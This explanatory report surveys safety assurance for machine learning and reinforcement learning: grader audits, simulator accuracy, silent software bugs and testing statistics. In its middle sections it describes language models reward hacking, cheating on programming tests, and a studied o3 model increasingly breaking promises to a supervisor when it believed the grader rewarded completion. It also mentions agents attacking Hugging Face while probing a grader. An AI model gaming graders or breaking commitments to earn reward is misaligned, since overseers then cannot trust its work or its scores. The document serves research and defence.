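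Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment, found a similar contrast between Qwen and Llama, and attributed it to contamination, meaning that the test problems were already in Qwen's pretraining data. The evidence for some contamination is good. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen could complete the rest from memory 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama. The gains also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition. A third group of researchers argues that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that the gains depend on how strong the model already is. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

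*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compared two snapshots of the same OLMo-2 model from different stages of its original training. Both were given the same stored answers with the same random rewards, but the results differed. The difference can't have come from which answers happened to be rewarded, so it must have come from the snapshots themselves.

The choice of questions matters too. According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), random rewards help only when the questions are narrow and the model already leans strongly towards the right kind of answer. An OLMo model trained with random rewards on 100 mathematics questions did much worse on school mathematics but kept its general knowledge and ability to follow instructions. With a broad set of questions, it got worse at everything.

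So for a language model, the data comes partly from the starting model and, through it, from the pretraining text. These experiments also show that test scores can mislead anyone who uses them to check a reward function. A team with a broken checker could have seen Qwen's score rise by 21 points and concluded that the checker worked.

### New abilities or better odds

If random rewards can bring out abilities a model already has, correct rewards might be doing much the same. Yue and colleagues tested this with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

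Imagine a model that solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises the first figure to 90% and lowers the second to zero:

| | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 128 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 16% | 96% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much better to use but can solve fewer problems. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Reinforcement learning improved results with one attempt, but the original models overtook the trained ones when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva problem set, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

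Lucky guesses could explain this, since a model with enough attempts will sometimes reach the right number by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the original model's reasoning by hand on 25 school problems it rarely solved, and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them. They also found that learning from a stronger model's answers did add new ways of reasoning. These findings support the slogan because they suggest that new abilities came from new data, while reinforcement learning mostly made existing abilities more reliable.

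*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) confirmed the main result on two smaller models. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compared twenty released pairs of models, before and after reinforcement learning, all of which reason at length before answering. It concludes that the training mainly helps models finish within their word limit and answer reliably, and only rarely enables them to solve problems they could not solve before.

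These findings don't establish a general limit on reinforcement learning. AlphaZero started from random play, so its training can't have brought out abilities it already had. Yue and colleagues studied open models from 2025 and suggested that longer training and more interaction with an environment might produce new abilities. AI companies have since greatly increased the amount of reinforcement learning they do.

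For safety, making an existing behavior more likely can matter as much as adding a new ability. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a test with 300 attempts will probably miss it. Training that rewards such answers, even by accident, can make them common without teaching the model anything new.

### Learning what the grader wants

The drone's reward was faulty, but a policy can also learn the wrong thing from a correct reward if its environment is too uniform. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which a policy was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the policy learned to run to the right. Nobody could tell from the training score whether it had learned to do that or to collect the coin. This is another example of underspecification,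 with game levels in place of images.

Researchers can't yet reliably predict which of several such goals a policy will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the resulting policies in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features of the environment drove what the policies later pursued.

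The obvious remedy for the coin problem is to put the coin in different places, which is the reinforcement-learning version of collecting more varied images. This remedy may not work against a model that has learned to work out what its grader (the automatic process that scores its answers) will reward. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking.

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), by one of Højmark's co-authors, distinguishes reward-hacking, getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend, from reward-seeking, reasoning about what would get a high reward and then doing it. The hovering drone is reward-hacking without any concept of a reward. A model is reward-seeking without hacking if it considers cheating on a programming test, decides that the grader would probably notice, and does the work properly.

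That second model behaves just as its developers want, so watching it work normally won't expose it. Højmark and colleagues instead changed what models believed about the grader:

1. They wrote two sets of synthetic documents. One set said that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other said the reverse.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on each set.
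3. They gave both copies a programming task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.
4. They compared how often each copy broke the promise.

The claims were presented in documents because a model might disbelieve them in a prompt, or recognise them as a test. The models were snapshots from one training run of OpenAI's o3, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

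| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 programming evaluations, the model also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences on harmless points of style, such as the choice of quotation mark. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, with no grader involved, the model's choices changed comparatively little over training. This makes it less likely that later snapshots were simply better at learning from documents.

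In a separate test, Højmark and colleagues compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. The original shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version by 86.

The o3 result comes from a single training run, and the effect may not appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, which has public snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. That was a brief course project, and Olmo 3 probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

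If reward-seeking does grow during training, the mix of environments may be part of the reason. *Physics of RL* gives a simple mathematical model in which each attempt at a task uses either reward-seeking or a skill specific to that task, and whichever scores better becomes more common. Learning in one environment can also carry over to others.

Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts, split evenly among environments. With 10 environments, each gets 1,000 attempts, which may be enough to learn its particular tricks, but with 1,000 environments, each gets only 10. A strategy that works everywhere, such as asking what the grader probably checks, can improve with all 10,000 attempts however many environments there are. In the model, enough variety lets reward-seeking outcompete the environment-specific tricks even if it starts out very rare.

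That conclusion depends on assumptions that the post calls partly unrealistic. Reward-seeking has to score better on average than the specific skills and carry over between environments at least as well as they do. A reader commented that arithmetic also carries over well and has nothing to do with reward. Varied environments may favour general strategies of every kind, including ones developers want.

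*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The Apollo Research team and co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research tested it on several training set-ups. They argue that developers need to know which pressures spread misaligned traits before they can design remedies that address the root cause.

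More variety in the training data usually helps an image classifier. In reinforcement learning, if the simple model is right about variety, it could correct one fault and encourage another. Placing the coin at random would penalise a policy that only runs to the right, but not one that correctly works out what the grader rewards, because that policy collects the coin wherever it is.

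## How can a reinforcement-learning system be assured?

A reinforcement-learning system has no dataset to inspect before training, so engineers have to assure the reward, the simulator and the way the policy explores, which will produce the policy's experience. They also have to test the trained policy. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS, York's method for supervised learning, to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL.

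### Plans in place of datasets

AMLAS-RL keeps the six stages of AMLAS. The biggest change is in the third.

| Stage | What changes from AMLAS | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Scoping | Nothing | Safety requirements for the component |
| 2. Safety requirements | Requirements concern sequences of actions | Requirements that engineers can train and test against |
| 3. Data management | Three plans replace the three datasets | Data requirements, a report justifying them, and the plans |
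| 4. Model learning | Engineers also design a reward function | Development log, trained policy, internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Tests follow a plan and look for reward hacking | Verification results and log |
| 6. Deployment | Engineers log the sequence of events before an error | Integration test results and error log |

The second stage changes because a single action is rarely safe or unsafe on its own. An engineer can compare a predicted bounding box with the correct one, but whether a left turn is safe depends on what the vehicle does next. Requirements for a policy therefore closely resemble those for the whole system, especially if the policy controls all of it.

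In the third stage, the four data properties from AMLAS apply to the simulator. The simulator has to reproduce real dynamics (accuracy), cover the operating environment (completeness) and supply inputs like those of the real sensors (relevance). For balance, the training plan has to make the policy explore widely and revisit some situations. This plan also sets how training episodes start and end, and what the developers record. A second plan covers the developers' own tests. An independent team writes a third plan, for verification, and does not show it to the developers.

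Engineers design the reward in the fourth stage, but the reward affects which situations the policy visits, and so affects the data that the third stage was supposed to settle. Imrie and colleagues leave this overlap for future work. In the meantime, a team that changes the reward should probably recheck its data requirements.

### A delivery vehicle with three requirements

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated two-wheeled vehicle that delivers goods. It has enough energy for 250 time steps, and has to reach a goal while avoiding one obstacle and eight zones that could damage its load. Everything starts in a random position. The requirements are that the vehicle:

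- reaches the goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions
- spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones
- hits the obstacle in at most 10% of missions.

| Test | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Hit the obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers' test, 1,000 random starts | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verification, 500 random starts | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
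| Verification, 250 starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed with random starts but failed the first two requirements when it started 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the third stage and revising the plans. The method worked here because the independent team found a weakness that averaging had hidden in the developers' test.

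A result of 602 successes in 1,000 missions is compatible with a true success rate from about 57% to 63%, so it doesn't establish that the vehicle meets the 60% requirement. The drop to 57.6% could also be due to chance, although chance is a less likely explanation for the longer time in unsafe zones.

A bigger problem is that the second requirement limits every mission, while the test measures an average. If the vehicle spent 5 steps in unsafe zones on 80% of missions and 60 steps on the rest, the average would be 16. That would look as good as the developers' result, but one mission in five would go far over the limit.

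### Reviewing the reward

An earlier York proposal, *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018), gives the reward a more central place. It sketches a safety argument for a system that may keep learning in use. The argument requires evidence that the system's current behaviour is safe and that the changes it makes in response to rewards and costs add no new hazards. If the system can't change safely, it must be able to move safely into a fail-safe state.

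Bragg and Habli warn that penalties that are too severe relative to rewards can make a policy too cautious to be useful, while penalties that are too mild can increase risk. Restricting what the system may try can also keep it from learning what is dangerous. They leave the supporting evidence to later work. AMLAS-RL verifies a finished policy, which largely avoids the hardest claim, that every future change will be safe. If that policy keeps learning in use, the verification results may no longer apply.

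The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Sufficiency of training data* says developers should show that training mitigates reward hacking. A sensible start is to compare the reward with each safety requirement. The delivery vehicle earns points at each step in proportion to how much closer it gets to the goal. It loses 0.1 points for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for hitting the obstacle.

| Requirement | What the reward contains | What is missing |
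| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach the goal before energy runs out | Points for getting closer | Any bonus for arriving, or penalty for running out of energy |
| At most 20 steps in unsafe zones | −0.1 for each step | The limit: the 21st step costs the same as the first |
| Hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions | −10 for each collision | The limit: nothing links the penalty to the 10% rate |

Ignoring discounting, the total points for progress are proportional to the difference between the vehicle's starting and final distances from the goal, so it can't earn extra points by driving back and forth. But a vehicle that stops just short of the goal earns almost as much as one that arrives.

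This may help explain the low success rate. In the developers' test, 60.2% of missions reached the goal and 7.6% hit the obstacle, so about 32% must have run out of energy. Successful missions used an average of only 89 of the 250 available steps, which suggests that many of the failed missions weren't just slow.

For each hazard, a reviewer can also work out the highest score a policy could get while causing it. For the drone that never lands, this would have shown that hovering scores higher than landing. Where nobody can calculate that score, engineers can train a policy to maximise the reward and study its highest-scoring runs.

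### Limits instead of penalties

The vehicle's penalties also imply a trade-off that someone should have to approve, since 100 steps in an unsafe zone cost exactly as much as a collision. Engineers can avoid fixing such exchange rates by keeping safety costs out of the reward. They then train the policy on a constrained objective:

maximise J(π)  subject to  E[ c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … ] ≤ d

J(π) is the expected reward, as before. The cost cₜ might be 1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 0 otherwise, and the limit d might be 20. This approach is known as a constrained Markov decision process, and Imrie and colleagues mention it as an alternative to penalties.

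One common way to train such a policy is to maximise the reward minus λ times the cost, adjusting λ during training. λ rises when the average cost is above the limit, so that unsafe steps are penalised more heavily, and falls when it is below. The engineers choose the limit, which they can trace back to a hazard, and the training algorithm sets the size of the penalty.

The constraint still applies to an average, so it would permit the vehicle that spends 60 steps in unsafe zones on one mission in five. Engineers could instead assign a cost of 1 once per mission, when the number of unsafe steps exceeds 20. The expected cost would then be the share of missions that break the limit, and d = 0.01 would allow one in a hundred. The policy would need a running count of unsafe steps as an input, because otherwise its actions couldn't depend on how close the mission was to the limit.

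Training can also produce a policy that does not meet the constraint, and even a policy that meets it has done so only in the simulator. An assessor still needs test results for each constraint.

### Errors in the simulator

To measure a simulator's accuracy, engineers can record a real flight, give the simulated drone the same motor commands from the same starting point, and compare where the two end up. The length of the comparison matters because small errors can add up. If the simulation is off by one centimetre per step, always in the same direction, the simulated drone will be two metres off after 200 steps, which is enough to miss the landing pad.

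The average error also understates the problem, because training favours policies that benefit from the simulator's errors, much as choosing models by test score favours lucky ones. Suppose there are 100 ways to land, each worth 50 points, and the simulator misjudges each by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5. The highest-scoring one will appear to be worth about 62.5 points, and real training compares far more than 100 possibilities.

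Engineers therefore need to measure accuracy on flights that the trained policy makes, as well as on flights by a human pilot. They need to measure it again after retraining, because the new policy may benefit from a different error. Varying the simulated wind, drag and motor strength between training flights also helps, because a trick that relies on one wrong value will then work less often.

Policies can transfer from simulators to real machines. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a physical version of a four-legged robot that researchers often simulate, and showed in *The Open Ant* that policies trained in simulation worked on it. *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026) reports similar success with a robot arm, including on tasks with new objects, although its policies are computer programs rather than trained networks.

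Such demonstrations show that a simulator is good enough for a task to succeed, but they usually involve too few trials to estimate how often rare failures occur. If a drone lands safely 20 times out of 20, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The trials also need to include the conditions in which the simulator's accuracy is most in doubt, such as strong gusts close to the ground.

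The delivery vehicle doesn't test this part of AMLAS-RL, because its operating environment is itself a simulation. Imrie and colleagues plan a larger demonstration in which they will train a policy in simulation and then use it on a physical robot.

### Dangerous situations that training rarely reaches

Even if a simulator models a hazard perfectly, the policy may never learn to deal with it. Suppose the delivery vehicle operates in an area four metres by four metres. The ring between 20 and 30 centimetres from the obstacle covers about 1% of that area, so only about 5 of the 500 planned training episodes would start there. The vehicle will also enter the ring while driving, but less and less often as the policy learns to keep away from obstacles.

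Engineers can log how often the policy enters each hazardous situation, just as they count night-time images of wheelchair users. The total isn't enough on its own, because a drone might meet strong gusts 10,000 times during training, but nearly always in the first hour, when it could barely fly. The log should therefore also record when each encounter happened, what the policy did and whether it recovered.

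If some situations occur too rarely in training, engineers can deliberately start episodes in them, just as they would stage photographs that a dataset lacks. This requirement would fit naturally in AMLAS-RL's training plan. For the vehicle, Imrie and colleagues also let training episodes run for 500 steps, twice as long as the energy supply allows, so that the policy could explore further.

Exploration becomes a hazard once training moves to a real machine. *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (van Wesel and Goodloe, 2017) describes the conflict between trying random actions and behaving predictably, as a safe system should. Limiting random actions makes training safer but can seriously reduce how much the policy learns.

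### Proving what a policy will do

Once learning has stopped, a policy without deliberate randomness always responds to the same input with the same action. Engineers can then try to prove some of its properties. Van Wesel and Goodloe give the example of an automatic gearbox that observes the car's speed, the engine speed and the current gear. If there are 31 possible car speeds, 10 bands of engine speed and 5 gears, the policy can face only 1,550 situations. To prove that it never shifts down from first gear, a computer checks the 310 in which the car is in first gear.

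It is harder to prove that the gearbox never makes the engine exceed 6,000 revolutions per minute, because that depends on how the engine responds. The proof needs both the policy and a model of the engine, and it holds only as far as that model is accurate.

The delivery vehicle has 48 distance readings. Even with ten levels for each, there would be 10⁴⁸ combinations, too many to check one at a time. For a small neural network, engineers can instead calculate bounds on the output that hold for a whole range of inputs. For example, a single unit might output a braking force of 2 × speed − distance, or zero if that is negative. If the speed is between 10 and 12 and the distance is between 0 and 15, the force must be between 5 and 24, so the vehicle brakes for every input in those ranges, including untested ones.

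In larger networks, simple bounds soon become too loose. For example, if a later layer subtracts one copy of that force from another, the result is always zero, but the bounds allow any value from −19 to 19. More exact methods divide the problem into cases, and the number of cases can double with each unit.

Another option is to analyse a simplified model of the policy and its environment together. The verification team in Imrie and colleagues' example describes each moment of a mission by the vehicle's status, its remaining energy and its distances from the obstacle and the unsafe zones. They use 5,000 trials to estimate the probability of moving from each of these states to each of the others. The PRISM software then calculates a 60.4% chance of reaching the goal and a 5.8% chance of hitting the obstacle.

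These figures agree with the random tests, but they come from more trials of the same policy in the same simulator, so they add little independent evidence. The simplified model also ignores the vehicle's heading, so it treats driving towards the obstacle and driving away from it as the same state when the distances are equal.

Someone has to check the formal requirements too. As printed, the formulae for the vehicle swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. This is presumably an error in the write-up, since the results aren't swapped, but model-checking software can't detect that kind of mistake.

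### Auditing environments and graders

A language-model agent's environment is usually a computer system in which it has a task to complete, and a grader decides its reward. The agent may study the grader as well as the task. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during a test seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the grader worked. The grader therefore needs to be assured as well.

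*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows on a small scale how a poor grader can harm training. A model had to replace a string of digits according to rules, but the grader checked only the last two digits. During training, the reward rose while the share of fully correct answers fell. When the researchers properly checked a quarter of the accepted answers and corrected the training signal, 95.2% of answers ended up correct, nearly as many as when they checked every accepted answer.

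The tests that grade published programming tasks are often faulty. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a language model write incorrect fixes for 49 real software bugs and ran each fix to compare its behaviour with the correct one. The tests accepted an incorrect fix for 22.4% of the bugs. With a stronger model, this rose to 57.8%, or 32.0% when the model couldn't see part of the correct fix. An audit that finds no faults is therefore evidence only about attackers as capable as the one the auditors used.

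Rajan also examined 873 fixes that had passed their tests and gone into a set used to train a coding model. Language models reviewed the fixes and classed 6.9% as wrong. A language model also wrote new tests to close the gaps in the existing ones, but 61.9% of the new tests rejected the correct fix. In one trial, a model acting as judge classed seven of eight faulty tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. Rajan concludes that auditors should settle such questions by running the code wherever they can.

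Some developers now audit environments before and during training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Xiaomi on a family of language models, describes how an agent attempted each programming task four times. A second agent compared the results with the task description, looking for wrong answers that passed and right answers that failed. Another agent then searched the environments for ways to cheat. The developers fixed what it found and repeated the search until it found nothing.

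Cheating still occurred in training, but Xiaomi reports that confirmed cases stayed below 2% of attempts. That is a good result, but 2% of the about 25,000 attempts in each training step would be 500, and the figure excludes any cheating the auditors missed.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) treated their 147 training environments as part of the system under test and audited them every one to three days. They made 305 fixes across 114 code repositories. In 60 environments, the feedback had revealed some form of the answer. Many faults showed up in the policy's attempts before anyone noticed them in the code, and blocking one way of cheating often led to another.

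Several graders also gave high scores to programs that did almost nothing. In one environment, a program that printed "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score. For tasks with valid and invalid cases, one of Zarov and colleagues' remedies is to add the share of valid cases the program gets right to the share of invalid cases it gets right, then subtract 1. A program that calls everything invalid scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, even if 93% of the cases are invalid.

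*Signed RL Environments* (2026) applies this idea by requiring that two honest solutions score 1 and a set of scripted cheats score 0 before a task is released. Robotics engineers could run a similar check with policies that do nothing, always brake or never land. Such a check would have caught the hovering drone problem before training began.

Thorough checking takes a lot of work, so it matters which answers auditors check. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) studies this choice for GRPO, a training method that scores each answer relative to the average of its group. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, a passing answer scores 0.9 above average when it is the only one of ten to pass, but only 0.1 above when nine pass. An answer that passes by cheating therefore influences training most when few others in its group pass.

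Auditing those groups first almost eliminated cheating within about ten training steps in all three runs on one set of programming problems. Auditing groups at random used about twice as many checks, yet 36% to 52% of later attempts still involved cheating. Targeted audits worked much better than random ones only when a detected cheat scored less than an ordinary failure.

### Standards for reinforcement learning

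Some developers have adopted these audits as their own practice, but safety standards lag behind. The first issue of ED-324, the planned aviation standard, won't cover reinforcement learning. EUROCAE plans a separate report on what reinforcement learning would require and where the standard falls short, with a target date of 30 June 2027. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) finds that engineers cannot yet assure autonomous AI systems as well as conventional safety-critical ones.

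## What has to be assured besides the data?

Suppose a carmaker's street images include enough wheelchair users at night, the labels are correct, and an independent team has checked both. The training program then shuffles the images, as such programs normally do, but a mistake in one line of code makes it shuffle the labels separately. Nearly every image is now paired with another image's labels. The stored files are still correct, so inspecting them won't reveal the mistake.

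This mistake is one of the real bugs described in *torchtest2* (2026), a paper about a tool that checks neural networks written in the PyTorch framework. It would make a detector so bad that somebody would soon notice. Other mistakes leave a detector that mostly works, and evidence about the data can't rule those out either.

### Faults that raise no error message

The torchtest2 tool looks for faults before training starts. Of the 28 entries in one bug collection, 13 stopped the program with an error message and 6 were questions from users. The other nine were silent bugs, where the program kept running but did the wrong thing. The tool could find only three of them. In a second collection, it could not find 15 of 18 silent training errors, including lost data in transfers between processors and a missing line in the training loop. These samples are small, but both suggest that most silent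 bugs are in the code around the model.

Engineers often use a compiler to rewrite a model as faster code for a particular processor. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, studied 116 confirmed bugs that made compiled models give wrong outputs without warning. Over one year, such bugs accounted for 19.2% of PyTorch's high-priority issues, almost as large a share as crashes. Five existing testing techniques together detected only 33.8% of the bugs in a benchmark. Some bugs appear only with extreme values or unusual settings, which ordinary test images may not produce. One bug stopped an OLMo language model from converging in training. The figures include only bugs that someone noticed and reported, so they don't show how often a typical project runs into one.

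Large models train on many processors at once, which adds ways to fail. Most of these failures seem obvious. Ma, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems*, examined 849 user-reported problems, and the most common were failed setups, memory problems and unexpected performance. But they left out problems that required changes to the frameworks' own code, where some silent bugs are. *TTrace* (2025) reproduced 11 silent bugs in this kind of code and found three new ones, which NVIDIA confirmed. In some, a processor used an outdated value, and in others, processors exchanged their results in the wrong order.

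All of these were accidents, but research shows that a dishonest trainer can also plant faults in a model without altering the data.

### The same parameters on another computer

Engineers usually train a model on powerful machines and run it somewhere else, such as on the small computer in a car. Even with identical parameters, the two computers may produce different outputs, because computers round numbers and the rounded total can depend on the order of addition. Software built to run models quickly often changes that order. For example, on a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1000 + 4 gives 1000, and adding another 4 still gives 1000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 gives 1010.

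*Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) points out that these differences are harmless when one answer scores well above the others, but matter when they change which answer scores highest. Suppose a detector draws a box around a person when its confidence is at least 0.5. The box stays if rounding moves the score from 0.930 to 0.929, but disappears if rounding moves it from 0.5003 to 0.4998. Scores this close to the threshold are most likely for people who are hard to see.

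The effect can be large in language models. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which Pape and colleagues changed only the inference engine, the program that runs a trained model, and kept the parameters, prompts, number format and hardware the same. One model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varied by 16.6 percentage points across five engines. The success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training, varied by 8.9 points. Some of the variation came from default settings that engineers could correct, and some came from rounding.

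Researchers routinely report which dataset they used, but they have no such convention for the engine. Pape and colleagues found that only about 36% of the papers they examined that released no code named the engine.

The choice of number format also matters. BF16 and FP16 both store a number in 16 bits, but BF16 keeps fewer significant digits. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) compared the probabilities that a training engine and an inference engine gave to the same answers, using the same parameters. With BF16 the mismatch grew quickly as answers got longer, and with FP16 it was about 24 times smaller. In reinforcement learning, a mismatch means that the optimiser is adjusting a slightly different policy from the one that generated the answers.

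Engineers may also compress a model by storing its parameters with fewer bits, sometimes only four. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) recommends fine-tuning with the same calculations as the compressed version that people will use. Otherwise, some of the training compensates for the mismatch instead of teaching the desired behaviour. Engineers have to compare the calculations in fine-tuning and deployment again whenever the deployment software changes.

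According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European aviation regulator EASA already expects engineers to document every change between the trained model and the version that flies, and to show that no change degrades the model's behaviour. If the onboard hardware changes, the earlier certification does not automatically carry over.

### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes such faults in a system with millions of users. In August and September 2025, users complained that the company's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic traced the decline to three bugs in the systems that run the models, rather than to any change in their training.

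One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of requests, but a routine change to how Anthropic spread work among servers raised this to 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users were affected much more than others. A separate configuration error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word.

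The third bug was in a compiler. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable candidates for each token. The bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong candidates, but only with certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. A workaround that engineers had added for a different problem happened to hide the bug until they fixed that problem and removed the workaround. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the outcome could depend on whether debugging tools were on.

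Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because they were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which an emergency brake may not have time to do. Anthropic decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users, since a test on a correctly configured server can't show that some requests are going to the wrong server.

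*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Anthropic, April 2026) describes faults outside the model, in the company's programming tool. One change was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it delete reasoning at every later turn as well, so the model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Another change added an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered scores on one evaluation by 3%. Customers who used the same models through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

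### A billion hours of testing

Testing the finished system can catch faults from any source, whether the data, the training code or the compiler. This works well for frequent failures. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate what testing would require to catch rare ones.

In commercial aviation, a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not be expected to happen even once in the operational life of all aircraft of a type. Those aircraft make 100 million to a billion flights in total, averaging about 90 minutes each, so the failure rate can be no more than about one per billion hours. The target for self-driving cars may be similar. American roads have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, and Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may expect self-driving cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that would be one fatal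 accident in roughly 300 million to 3 billion hours.

Suppose a system has run for n hours without a failure, and engineers know nothing else about it. If they considered every failure rate equally likely beforehand, the chance that it will run for another m hours without failing is

n / (n + m)

If a system has run for n hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failure is therefore one half. Even for 50–50 odds of a billion hours without failure, engineers would have to test the system for a billion hours, or about 115,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies day and night would still take more than a century. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than one per billion hours, they would need about three times as much testing.

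The tests also have to be a random sample of real use, someone has to judge each result correctly, and the future has to resemble the past. Retraining can break this last condition, since changing only the random seed can change how a model behaves on unusual inputs.

Testing may be enough for less critical systems. About 3,000 uses without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 uses. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this approach for some AI systems, but warn that typical AI benchmarks are not statistically valid tests of this kind.

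### What confidence in the design adds

Aircraft makers avoid having to test a system for 115,000 years by first examining how it works and how engineers built it. They test it once they have good reason to believe that it contains few or no faults. Conservative Bayesian inference can combine the evidence from this examination with the test results.

Let p be the engineers' confidence, before testing, that the system has no fault that could cause the failure. If they are right, it will never fail in that way. If they are wrong, it fails at some unknown rate λ. After n hours without a failure, the chance of another m is

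[ p + (1 − p) e^(−λ(n + m)) ] / [ p + (1 − p) e^(−λn) ]

The method is conservative because it uses whichever λ gives the lowest answer. For m = 10n, the worst case is a fault that would probably stay hidden for n hours but would probably cause a failure in the next 10n. These are the resulting minimum chances:

| Confidence before testing that there is no such fault | Chance of 10n more hours without failure, at least |
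| --- | --- |
| 99% | 99.3% |
| 95% | 96.4% |
| 50% | 59.6% |

If engineers are already 95% confident in a system, Bloomfield and Rushby can say that n hours without failure make another 10n likely. Without any prior confidence, the earlier formula gives a probability of n/(11n), or about 9%. Most of the 96.4% therefore comes from the engineers' initial 95%, and the conclusion depends on how good their reasons are for that figure.

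Bootstrapping reduces the required testing further. The billion hours cover the whole life of a fleet, but only a few aircraft fly in the first year. If they fly 100,000 hours in total, engineers need only about 10,000 hours of testing beforehand, which ten copies could complete in six weeks. If the first year passes without a failure, that experience provides evidence of safety for the next year, when more aircraft are flying. The first passengers take a greater risk than later ones, though Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this risk is still acceptably low. Software updates complicate the argument, because experience with the old version may not apply to the new one.

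With a neural network, the difficulty is getting the initial confidence. For ordinary code, that confidence comes from tracing each part to a requirement and checking it. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that carefully selected training data can provide enough confidence instead. Engineers have limited control over the model of the world that a network forms from its data, and they can do little to inspect it. For example, deleting race from the loan records doesn't stop a network from relying on postcodes.

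A detector that misses 2% of pedestrians in tests clearly has faults. If any of those misses could lead to a collision, p is zero. Better data might reduce the misses to 1%, but p would still be zero. To justify a higher p, engineers would need something else in the car to make the misses harmless.

### Simpler checks around the learned component

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two approaches to assurance. In the trustworthiness perspective, engineers try to assure the learned component itself through careful training, fine-tuning and examination. In the dependability perspective, which Bloomfield and Rushby favour, engineers rely on the component as little as possible. They surround it with simpler systems, called guards, that check its behaviour while it runs and step in when necessary. If engineers can assure a guard in the ordinary way, they can make strong claims about the whole system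 even when the component is unreliable.

For example, an unmanned aircraft might be safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can track its position, and a conventional guidance system can take over if the aircraft approaches the edge. A neural network can then fly the aircraft, and nobody has to know how it determines the route.

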